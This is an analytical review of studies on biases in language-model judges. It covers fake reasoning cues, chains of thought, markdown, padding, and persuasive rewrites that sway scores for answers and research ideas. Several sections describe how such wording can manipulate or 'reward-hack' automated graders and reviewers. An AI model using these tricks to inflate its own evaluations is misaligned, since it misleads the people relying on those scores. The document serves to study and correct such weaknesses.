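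Another explanation is that judges fill in the missing steps themselves. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example from formal logic, in which a solution concluded "controlled" from the facts "operational" and "dispensers" but left out the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, while the language model judges accepted it. A judge that fills in missing steps isn't necessarily responding to good prose, because it could do the same with a badly written solution.

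Competent readers also fill in gaps, so a high coverage score isn't always a mistake. GPT-4.1 scored the most heavily cut solutions 0.78 points lower when it had a list of the deletions, but the list may make it harsher than a human reader would be. No person scored the shortened solutions for comparison.

Some graders instead penalize minor flaws too heavily. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* reports that an omitted trivial step or a mislabelled point could lead its grader to treat everything that followed as unproven.

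### Showing the judge a chain of thought

A chain of thought gives a judge more evidence about an answer, but its prose can also sway the judge. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked ten judges whether answers were correct, with and without showing them the chain of thought. The questions came from two factual and two mathematical datasets.

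Qwen3-8B answered factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and only 23.2% of its answers were right. The table below shows the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Wrong, answer only | Wrong, with chain | Right, answer only | Right, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
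| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

Seeing the reasoning chain made the weaker judges more likely to accept wrong answers. The same thing happened on a balanced set of 140 competition mathematics answers, where Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of the 70 wrong answers without the chain and 59 with it. GPT-4o accepted one without the chain and six with it.

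Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use the chain as evidence. On Natural Questions, seeing the chain raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall accuracy from 75.8% to 84.0%. But rejecting every answer would have scored 76.8%, because most of the answers were wrong. Seeing the chain also led Claude to reject 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. Much of its improvement therefore came from rejecting more answers overall rather than from better telling right answers from wrong ones.

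The prompt may have contributed to this. The researchers told the judge to say "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, and they counted "uncertain" as a rejection. Chains of thought often contain hesitation, such as "Hmm. Maybe the answer is 1958", which could make a careful judge less sure of a correct answer.

Strong judges did much worse when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers without the chain and 87% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's chains are plausible and well structured even when they are wrong. This fits the earlier finding that word patterns partly predict judges' verdicts, but here too content differs as well as style.

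All the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so these figures may overstate the problem for current models.

### Irrelevant facts in the chain

Tu and colleagues then tried to separate fluency from factual accuracy. They inserted four sentences of general knowledge, unrelated to the question, into the chains. One said that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. In other versions they made some of the sentences false, for example by changing 365 days to 100.

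The table shows the percentage of answers that judges accepted on another sample from Natural Questions, in which 44.8% of the answers were right. In the "false" version as printed in the paper's appendix, three of the four sentences contain a false claim.

| Judge | Original chain | True facts at start | True facts at end | False facts at start | False facts at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 | 76.2 |
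| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 | 71.6 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

For most judges, the interruption mattered more than whether the inserted facts were true. True facts at the start cut Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate by 30 points, and making them false cut it by another 13. GPT-4o's rate also fell by 30 points with true facts but was slightly higher with false ones. Facts at the end usually had a smaller effect, which Tu and colleagues compare to a person losing trust in an argument that starts badly.

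The study describes inserting true statements as a test of fluency, but each inserted sentence is fluent. The insertions make the chain less relevant, and a judge asked to grade coherence would be right to deduct points for that. These judges, however, were supposed to assess whether the answer was correct, and the Earth's orbit has no bearing on when Toyota first came to the United States. A human reader might also become suspicious of a chain that opens with random facts, but the study has no human baseline.

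Other additions can lower a score. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 97% of the verdict changes that followed an emotional rewrite went against the altered answer, as did 89% of those that followed the addition of a fabricated citation.

### Phrases and arguments that imitate thinking

In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges are affected by phrases such as "Let me think", which resemble the way many models write when they reason but contain no reasoning. The judges were seven ordinary models and ten reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. Each judge chose the better answer in 100 pairs from each of four preference datasets and four factual subjects.

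A superficial cue is a short phrase placed between the two answers: "wait… wait… wait", "Let me think" or "However, on the second thought". An imitation chain of thought comes after both answers and supports the wrong one. The shortest version is only a claim that most experts agree. Longer versions contain several steps of bad reasoning, or start with the right answer and follow it with a fake reconsideration.

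These are the average results for the three superficial cues:

| | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data: accuracy without → with cue | 73.8% → 66.4% | 68.8% → 63.7% |
| Preference data: verdicts unchanged | 80% | 75% |
| Factual subjects: accuracy without → with cue | 86.0% → 82.5% | 81.5% → 78.9% |
| Factual subjects: verdicts unchanged | 88% | 84% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are generally more robust. These models changed their verdicts less often than the reasoning models did, but they lost slightly more accuracy. The reasoning models' changes must have gone in both directions more often, with some correcting earlier mistakes. Random variation could explain part of this, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes repeated answers differ. The robustness measure doesn't subtract the changes that would occur if the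 same judge saw the original pair again.

The wrong answer also always came second in the tests of superficial cues. Any interruption might push a judge towards whatever follows it, and the study didn't test this with a neutral phrase. The cue "However, on the second thought" is a particular problem because a judge could reasonably read it as the writer withdrawing the first answer.

Imitation chains lowered accuracy more on the chemistry questions. Ordinary models were right 78% of the time on the original pairs but only 39% to 43% with an imitation chain, which is worse than guessing. Reasoning models fell from 76% to between 55% and 59%. The comparison is approximate because the order of the answers was random only in the tests with imitation chains, but the difference is large. On Truthy-DPO, a preference dataset about factual accuracy, reasoning models had no advantage over ordinary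 models. With the brief appeal to experts, reasoning models were right 44% of the time and ordinary models 49%.

Wang and colleagues tested two prompts for reducing the effect on chemistry and Truthy-DPO. One warned the judge against superficial cues and weak logic, and the other told it to reflect on its own reasoning. On chemistry pairs with a superficial cue, the prompts raised reasoning models' accuracy by 4 to 10 points, while ordinary models' results ranged from a 2-point loss to an 8-point gain. The tables don't show how the prompts affected pairs without a cue, so the gains may partly reflect better judgment of chemistry answers rather than less bias.

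The prompts didn't reliably help on Truthy-DPO. The 8-point fall in reasoning models' average accuracy that the paper highlights after the self-reflection prompt comes entirely from o1-mini, whose accuracy dropped from 99% to 20%. The average for the other nine models barely changed. o1-mini's drop needs a separate explanation and isn't good evidence that reflection harms reasoning models in general.

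### Does reasoning make judges more consistent?

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, reached a more favourable conclusion about judges that reason before the verdict. They compared the same small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, which is cleaner than comparing different models. For the bias tests they used only the 4-billion-parameter model.

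Consistency, or how often the verdict stays the same after a change that shouldn't affect it, averaged about 91% with reasoning and 85% without.

| Change | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Name of the supposed author | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Author's demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
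| Irrelevant sentence about an author | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Longer version of the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

The two studies tested different things. Jayarao and colleagues did not test "let me think" or an imitation chain of thought, and most of their changes concern the answers' order, author or popularity. A judge could become better at ignoring an author's name and still be misled by an argument that resembles its own reasoning.

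The papers are closest on claims about popular or expert opinion. A claim that 90% of people prefer an answer is much like a claim that most experts do. Reasoning helped the small Qwen3 model resist the claim about popular opinion. On chemistry, Wang and colleagues' reasoning models were right 55% of the time after the claim about expert opinion, compared with 42% for ordinary models. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the papers' conclusions suggest. It mainly concerns superficial cues and preference data, where Wang and colleagues' evidence is weakest.

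*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were consistently less susceptible to various biases than judges that didn't reason. It also found that some judges with high accuracy on unaltered answers were still easy to sway, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to robustness.

### Shuffled sentences and repeated padding

Shuffling sentences is a long-standing test of coherence, and repeating them is a simple test of whether a judge rewards length. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses both, and also spoils texts by cutting off the end, changing numbers and removing names. The judge compares each spoiled text with the original, in both orders, and should always choose the original.

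KC tested one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 7B, on ten texts in each of four languages. Out of 40 verdicts on padded texts per language, the judge preferred the padded version three times in English, ten in Hindi, and seven each in Arabic and Swahili. It usually didn't prefer a text just for being longer, at least when the extra text was plain repetition. The difference between English and Hindi could easily be due to which ten texts were chosen.

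Repetition is also unusually easy to spot. Jayarao and colleagues had a model expand the worse answer instead, and this changed about 26% of their judge's verdicts when the judge didn't reason and 17% when it did.

KC gives no separate result for shuffling, so BabelJudge doesn't yet show how well its judge recognises incoherent text. Across all five kinds of damage, the judge chose the original in 81.5% of English verdicts and 66% of Swahili ones, excluding ties. But when the order of the two texts was swapped, its verdict stayed the same for only 63% of the English pairs.

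A judge could pass a shuffling test and still miss the logical faults that matter most in a chain of reasoning. Indirect evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who built a measure of coherence from a language model's internal states rather than from a judge's scores. They reported how strongly it responded to altered text, in standard deviations of normal variation. Heavily shuffled sentences scored 358, contradictions 84, reversals of cause and effect 26, and a harmless paraphrase 6.

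### Stylistic bias or a missed error

A judge model shows stylistic bias when its verdict changes although the reasoning is the same. If its verdict stays the same after someone adds an error to the reasoning, the judge has instead missed the error.

The altered steps in C2-Faith test error detection, as does the missing rule in *LogicGraph*. Mittal and Arike kept the style of each solution roughly the same, so a judge's failure to notice an altered step is not in itself evidence of stylistic bias. The high coverage scores they report also show failures to notice gaps, even if fluent prose turns out to be part of the cause.

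A preference for repeated padding is stylistic bias because the extra sentences add nothing. A change of verdict after "let me think" is also stylistic bias if it's larger than the change after a neutral phrase. Tu and colleagues' irrelevant facts add content, but it doesn't bear on the answer, so their effect on judgments of correctness is best treated as spillover.

Tests that use complete chains of thought or imitation chains do not separate errors caused by style from errors caused by content. A false argument can persuade a judge through its claims as well as its wording, and a judge that accepts "most experts agree" may give too much weight to expert opinion. It is also unclear whether wording caused o4-mini to miss the wordy steps in C2-Faith. To find out, researchers would have to write each false step once in symbols and once in words, and compare how often the judge catches each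 version.

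## The same answer in markdown and in plain prose

Markdown is a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type, and chatbots use it heavily. It suits a test of stylistic bias because adding or removing it leaves the content almost unchanged. Soumik ran such a test on five judges in 2025.

### Preferences for markdown and length

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each of 50 answers twice, once in markdown and once in plain prose. Ten questions each covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and creative writing. Every judge saw every pair in both orders and chose one version or called a tie. Soumik also tested length, using 50 pairs of a short answer and an expanded one, and 25 pairs of a complete answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length.

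| Judge | Preference for markdown (b) | Preference for the longer version (b) | Chose complete over cut answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

As before, b is one version's share of wins minus the other's. If there are no ties, +0.76 means markdown wins 88% of the time, because 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. With 10% ties, it would win 83% and lose 7%. Each markdown figure comes from 100 verdicts on 50 pairs, so the margin of error on GPT-4o's +0.10 is at least 0.2. GPT-4o may therefore have no preference, but the other four clearly have one.

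The order of the answers can also change a judge's verdict, though it had little effect when both answers were identical. No judge's preference for one position exceeded 0.04 in that test, but it is an easy one because the judge can call a tie. On 400 pairs of real chatbot answers, Soumik asked for each verdict in both orders and recorded a tie if the two disagreed. The share of ties rose by 9 to 17 percentage points, depending on the judge, with the largest rise for GPT-4o. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, got a similar result for GPT-4o with different data. Swapping two answers changed 21% of its verdicts, beyond the changes from repeating a prompt.

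The judges differ on whether they prefer longer or shorter answers, which contradicts the paper's summary claim that all five prefer concise ones. That claim comes from an earlier scoring method, which assumed that the first answer in each pair was the longer one. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" text had come out shorter than the original, so the first answer was the shorter one.

Combining the old and corrected scores separates each model's preference in the 34 normal pairs from its preference in the 16 odd ones. Let x be the longer answer's wins minus its losses in the normal pairs, and y the same in the odd pairs. The old score is (x − y)/50 and the corrected score is (x + y)/50. For Gemini 2.5 Pro these are −0.24 and +0.40, so x is 4 and y is 16. Gemini therefore chose the longer answer in all 16 odd pairs but had almost no preference in the normal ones. For Claude, x is −22 and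 y is again 16, so it also chose the longer answer in every odd pair but strongly preferred the shorter one in the normal pairs.

This calculation assumes that the verdicts barely changed between the two versions of the paper. If that is true, much of the apparent preference for longer answers comes from pairs in which the expansion failed. A failed expansion may have lost content, and a judge would then be right to prefer the longer original.

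### Stronger in mathematics than in fiction

The preference for markdown depended heavily on the topic. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown in all 20 of their verdicts, for a b of 1.00, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.95. GPT-4o and Llama scored much lower, at 0.35 and 0.25. In creative writing, the scores ranged from +0.40 for Flash to −0.45 for GPT-4o, and Claude scored zero.

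Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read. If so, part of the judges' preference for markdown is justified when they grade readability, but none of it is when they grade validity. The basic prompt asked only for an overall verdict, so the experiment can't show which criterion the judges applied. With only ten questions per topic, the estimates of the differences between individual judges are also rough.

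### What people chose

To find out whether readers share the preference, Soumik and one volunteer each read 30 of the pairs in random order and chose the version they would rather read and use. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, for a combined rate of 57%. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. A third annotator picked the first answer every time, and Soumik excluded those responses.

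| | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Markdown rate minus human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | +33 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | +27 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | +17 points |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | −3 points |

For one annotator and 30 pairs, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 18 points. Pooling both annotators' 60 choices lowers it to about 13 points, but this treats the choices as independent even though both annotators judged the same 30 pairs. The gaps for both Gemini models and Claude exceed the 18-point margin, but Llama's 17-point gap does not. Including the judge's own sampling error widens the margin to about 22 points, which Claude's 27-point gap only narrowly exceeds.

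Llama's gap looks small because Llama called a tie on about a quarter of the pairs, an option the people didn't have. Splitting the ties evenly would raise its markdown rate to 85% and its gap to 28 points, which would also survive. The same adjustment would put GPT-4o at 57%, the same as the people.

These margins don't account for differences between readers, which two annotators are too few to measure. One annotator was also the study's author and knew its purpose. The annotators saw rendered headings and bold type, whereas a language model receives the number signs and asterisks that produce them, so a person and a model judge may be responding to different things.

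Larger human datasets suggest that people like formatting, though perhaps only mildly. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. In a regression that controlled for which model wrote each answer and for other formatting, an increase of one standard deviation in bold type went with 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%. The odds were 9% higher for the same increase in headings and 7% higher for lists.

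These are associations, and formatted answers also tend to be longer. When Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for length and language, the figure for bold type fell to 11% and the one for lists could no longer be distinguished from zero. The votes can't be compared directly with Soumik's pairs, in which one answer has all the formatting and the other has none. An earlier paper by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, *From Lists to Emojis*, also found a stronger human preference, with strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators as well as in GPT-4. The 30 pairs don't show that readers are indifferent to markdown, but a 97% preference is much harder to explain as ordinary taste.

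### Better agreement and lower bias

Soumik tried several ways to make the judges less biased. The changes in formatting bias below come from the earlier version of the paper and are averages over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude, GPT-4o and Llama.

| Strategy | What it does | Change in formatting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | Asks in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts disagree | −0.12 |
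| Rubric | Scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 10; the higher total wins | Smaller reduction than step-by-step analysis |
| Step-by-step analysis | Requires a written analysis before the verdict | −0.14 |
| Repeated votes | Asks three times with different amounts of randomness and takes the majority | Not reported |
| Combination | Uses swapped order, the rubric and step-by-step analysis together | −0.26 |

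The combination reduced the average bias from 0.84 to 0.58. Even then, markdown would still win 79% of comparisons if there were no ties.

The reductions are less certain than they look in the table, because the earlier version always showed markdown first. It reported biases of 0.76 to 0.92 for all five judges, including GPT-4o, whose figure is now 0.10. Averaging over both orders can't explain the whole change. A judge's bias under the swapped-order strategy must equal its average over the two orders if there are no ties, and would usually be smaller if there are. But the earlier swapped-order figure was 0.72, and the later averages for the same four judges have a mean of about 0.49. Something else must have changed, possibly the models, since the name "GPT-4o" referred to whichever version OpenAI was serving at the time.

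Repeated votes are unlikely to reduce a bias that appears in every vote. If a judge chooses markdown 88% of the time and its votes are independent, markdown will win a majority of three votes 96% of the time, and b will rise from 0.76 to 0.92. If the three votes are always the same, b stays at 0.76.

Panels of different models can share a bias too. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) measured how far richly formatted rewrites moved a panel's score on a ten-point scale. The average shift was 0.92 points with majority voting and 0.51 with simple averaging. It fell to 0.30 with a method that first learns from test rewrites which combinations of judges react to formatting. Some of the rewrites also added content, so not all of the shift was a mistake. Majority voting may look especially bad because its result tends to move by a whole point or not at all.

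Agreement with people is a different measure. Soumik calculated it on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preference labels, using 400 comparisons. These are the values of Cohen's kappa:

| Judge | Basic prompt | Swapped order | Rubric | Step by step | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.455 | 0.480 | 0.457 | 0.459 | 0.463 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.416 | 0.502 | 0.451 | 0.449 | 0.549 |
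| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.358 | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.445 | 0.522 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.440 | 0.503 | 0.480 | 0.457 | 0.529 |
| GPT-4o | 0.440 | 0.485 | 0.427 | 0.456 | 0.473 |

With the combination, Claude's verdicts matched the human label 69.5% of the time, up from 58.0%, and Flash's matched it 71.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Only these two improvements remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

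A judge can agree with people more often without becoming less biased towards markdown. People called a tie in 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons, while every judge except Claude did so in only 3% or 4% with the basic prompt. Swapping the order of the answers produces more ties, and some of them will match human ties regardless of the judge's formatting bias. This probably explains part of Flash's gain, but not Claude's, because the combination halved Claude's ties. The people may also have favoured formatted answers, in which case removing a judge's bias could reduce its agreement with them.

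The combination did worse on LLMBar, a set of comparisons in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. In the earlier version of the paper, it lowered the accuracy of four of the five judges, and Llama's fell from 65.5% to 53.5%. A tie is always wrong on this test, so the combination loses accuracy by turning every disagreement into a tie. Step-by-step analysis alone improved all five judges, by 1.5 to 13 points. It is the safer choice for grading reasoning, where one answer is often better.

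### Newer judges

All five of Soumik's judges are now out of date. More recent studies test length, citations and layout, but none repeats the comparison of markdown with plain prose on current models.

The newest judges seem to penalize padding. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. When they padded the better of two answers, all five models switched their verdict to the other answer in more than 5% of cases beyond chance, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding. The judges had instructions to ignore length, so Lukassen and colleagues count the changed verdicts as bias. But both answers were meant to be correct, and the "better" one was better only in clarity and coherence. Padding could easily have made it the less clear of the two, in which case the changed verdict would be right.

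Other recent judges still tend to choose longer texts when the extra length may carry information. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. The comparisons did not hold content fixed, so the longer summaries may have covered more. The two results are compatible if judges reward extra content and punish filler, as Soumik's judges did when they preferred complete answers to cut ones.

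Citation-like elements can affect a judge's choice more than length does. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) added them to answers without changing the substance. On questions from the HotpotQA dataset, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude and 47.2% for DeepSeek. The Claude and DeepSeek figures mean no preference if the judges had to pick a winner, but a clear preference for citations if most of the remaining verdicts were ties. GPT-5.5 also chose a worse answer with citations in 50.5% of cases, and a prompt that warned against citations reduced this to zero. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, however, the 2026 models tended to turn against better answers that carried invented citations.

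Converting markdown to prose usually means rewriting bullet points as sentences, so a judge could be reacting to the new wording rather than the layout. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a cleaner test of layout, which changes only blank lines, spaces and indentation and expects the score to stay the same. That expectation is right for correctness or validity, but less so for readability, because a page without paragraph breaks is harder to read.

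## The same research idea in fifteen versions

The wording of a research idea can make it sound more important without improving the science. In August 2026, Ji and colleagues released SciStyleBench, a benchmark that tests whether such wording changes a judge's scores. It contains 600 ideas from papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences, in subjects such as computer science, biology and economics. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each idea in 14 ways, so each has 15 versions including the original.

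Judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity, in three settings:

- **No background:** The judge saw only the idea.
- **Field background:** The judge also saw titles and abstracts from a fixed pool of papers in the idea's field.
- **Idea-specific background:** The judge saw the titles and abstracts of 50 papers that a search had found for that idea.

All versions of an idea came with the same papers in the same order, so differences in the literature can't explain a change in score. Each setting had 9,000 texts.

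### What each version changes

Suppose the idea is to retrain a weather model on its worst forecasts and see whether it improves. Eight of the rewrites might treat it like this:

| Version | What the rewrite does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Expands the description | We carry out a study in which we take the model, retrain it on its worst forecasts, and then examine whether its forecasts improve. |
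| Visionary | Adds a grand narrative | In pursuit of a world where no storm is a surprise, we retrain the model on its worst forecasts. |
| Overconfident | Makes claims sound more certain | Retraining the model on its worst forecasts will improve it. |
| Novelty-stressing | Adds claims of originality | In a radical departure from earlier work, we retrain the model on its worst forecasts. |
| Application-stressing | Emphasises practical value | To give farmers earlier warnings, we retrain the model on its worst forecasts. |
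| Hollow | Removes the support, keeps the persuasion | We use a powerful learning strategy to transform weather forecasting. |
| Flawed | Adds a logical weakness | We retrain the model on its worst forecasts and test it on those same forecasts. |
| Enriched | Adds substance | We retrain the model on its worst forecasts from 2015 to 2020 and test it on 2021, against a model retrained on random forecasts. |

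The first five versions should change only the style, and the next three change the substance. Four more combine these changes. One is hollow but stresses vision and novelty, one is flawed but overconfident, one is enriched and verbose, and one is pure hype that stresses vision, novelty and application. The remaining three are the original, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetoric.

A change in style sometimes changes the substance too. "Will improve it" is a stronger claim than "see whether it improves", and a careful reviewer could reasonably give the stronger version a lower score.

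Two annotators checked the style-only rewrites by comparing pairs of texts. According to the paper's text, 93.1% of 320 pairs preserved the scientific substance, 90.9% seemed equal in quality, and 97.9% differed mainly in presentation. The accompanying table covers only 240 pairs, 40 for each of six versions, and has slightly lower rates of 92.5%, 89.7% and 97.8%. It omits the versions that stress novelty and applications. If the annotators also compared 40 pairs of each of these, the total would be 320, and about 95% of the omitted pairs would have preserved the substance. A smaller problem is that the table gives some shares as 98.3%, which is impossible with 40 pairs.

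The rewrites are good enough for a test of average effects. The hype version, the least faithful, kept the same substance in 87.5% of pairs and the same perceived quality in 82.5%. The table doesn't cover the hollow, flawed and enriched versions, so the claim that an enriched idea is better than a plain one depends largely on whether DeepSeek-V3 followed its instructions.

### Three measures

The style bias index measures how much style changes the scores when the substance stays the same. In the printed formula, it is the average over ideas and criteria of

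|(J(styled) − J(plain)) − (J(paraphrase) − J(plain))|

where J is the judge's score. The plain version's score appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels and leaves

|J(styled) − J(paraphrase)|

Ji and colleagues included the paraphrase as a control for the effect of rewriting, but this formula doesn't remove that effect. Suppose a verbose version scores 0.9 points above the plain one. The index is 0.5 if the paraphrase scores 0.4 above the plain version, and 1.3 if it scores 0.4 below. Random variation in the paraphrase's score can therefore make a judge look more biased.

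Taking the absolute value also removes the direction of the change. One judge might score the visionary rewrite 1.5 points above the paraphrase for one idea and 1.5 points below it for another, while a second judge scores it 1.5 points above for both. The index is 1.5 for both judges, although the first judge's average change is zero. The second judge systematically rewards visionary prose, while the first may just be inconsistent.

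The other two measures are rates, and higher is better:

- **Substance recognition rate:** how often the judge scores the better idea higher, with enriched against plain, plain against hollow, and plain against flawed.
- **Adversarial win rate:** how often a strong idea in plain prose scores higher than a weak idea in persuasive prose.

Ties count as losses in both. A judge that chose at random and never tied would score about 0.5, but a judge that often gives equal scores can score much lower even if it never prefers the weaker idea.

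### How the judges did

Four general-purpose models scored the ideas without any help. Their average style bias index was 0.566, their substance recognition rate was 0.504 and their adversarial win rate was 0.554. These are the averages for each judge over the three settings:

| Judge | Style bias index | Substance recognition | Adversarial wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
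| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The overall averages don't describe any of these judges well. Llama's scores changed the most with style, and it rarely scored the better idea higher. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, was the best at recognising substance, although its scores changed with style more than twice as much as those of Qwen3.5-27B. None of the four is among the strongest models now available, so the results are weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do.

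The individual rates are also less precise than the paper suggests. Its printed standard errors equal p(1 − p)/100, which is the variance of a rate p from 100 comparisons. The standard error is the square root of that variance. For a rate of 0.5 it is 0.05, not 0.0025, so the margin of error in a single setting is about 10 percentage points.

Giving the judges literature on the specific idea lowered the average style bias index from 0.73 to 0.32, but most of the fall came from Llama. Substance recognition also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44. The background papers may have led judges to score everything more similarly, which would lower both figures.

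### Is a change in clarity a bias?

Clarity scores changed the most with style, by an average of 1.185 points, followed by feasibility scores at 0.702. If these averages cover the same judges and settings as the overall average of 0.566, the other three criteria changed by about 0.31 on average, and the overall average without clarity would be about 0.41.

Some of the change in clarity is probably justified, because a wordy version can be harder to read than a plain one. The annotators compared scientific quality, not clarity, so we have no human baseline for how much of the 1.185 points is bias. The change in feasibility is better evidence of spillover, since a grand vision doesn't make an experiment easier to carry out.

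*Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review* (Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of complete papers, separates the two effects more clearly. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 ICLR submissions in two pairs of styles. One pair imitated native and non-native academic English, both grammatical, and the other used confident and hedged wording. Six models then reviewed each version separately.

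Four of the six reviewers gave the native-like version the higher clarity score more often, by ratios of 1.3 to 2.1. Their scores for soundness, significance and evidence barely changed. A good judge should score this way if readers also find the native-like version clearer, but the study didn't test whether they do.

Confident wording raised the scores for soundness, significance and evidence from all six reviewers, but raised the clarity score from only three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident version the higher clarity score ten times as often as the hedged one. The effect on clarity could be reasonable, because hedges make sentences longer and vaguer, but confident wording adds no evidence.

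Part of the effect on evidence may not be a mistake. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. If a paper keeps saying that its results "appear" to hold, a reviewer has some reason to wonder whether the researchers doubt them.

### Which styles raise the score?

Ji and colleagues plot average score changes in a figure, but their text doesn't report which styles raised scores and which lowered them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, give the direction for some similar styles. They had two models rewrite 120 ICLR submissions in six pairs of opposite styles, and five AI reviewers rated the results. The average changes in the overall rating, on a scale up to 10, include:

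| What the rewrite changes | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Sophistication of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Caution about novelty and scope lowered scores more than boldness raised them. The changes in novelty and evidence also affected contribution and soundness scores more than presentation scores. In SciStyleBench, by contrast, clarity was the most sensitive criterion. The difference could come from the judges or from text length, since a complete paper gives a reviewer much more to assess than its prose.

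Vasu and colleagues also found that hedging lowered scores more than confidence raised them. All six reviewers scored the hedged papers below the originals, but only two scored the confident papers above them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the originals an average of 4.68, the confident versions 4.58 and the hedged versions 4.17. Adding emphatic words to the hedged papers lowered their scores further. Authors probably gain more by avoiding excessive caution than by boasting.

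It is less clear whether judges reward complicated prose. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) compared ChatGPT's scores for 99,277 articles with expert scores from the UK's national research assessment. In many fields, ChatGPT's scores were more strongly associated with long and complex abstracts than the experts' were. This is a correlation, and difficult research may need complex abstracts. Vocabulary and syntax had almost no effect in Li and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that complex wording alone has little effect on scores, at least with newer models and complete papers.

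Real scores also move in opposite directions, as in the example of +1.5 and −1.5. In Li and colleagues' data, emphasising the evidence raised the ratings of papers that started at 1 to 3 by an average of 1.05 points, but lowered those that started at 8 to 10 by 0.19. Part of this is regression to the mean, because some very low ratings are low by chance and a second review will tend to be higher even if nothing changes.

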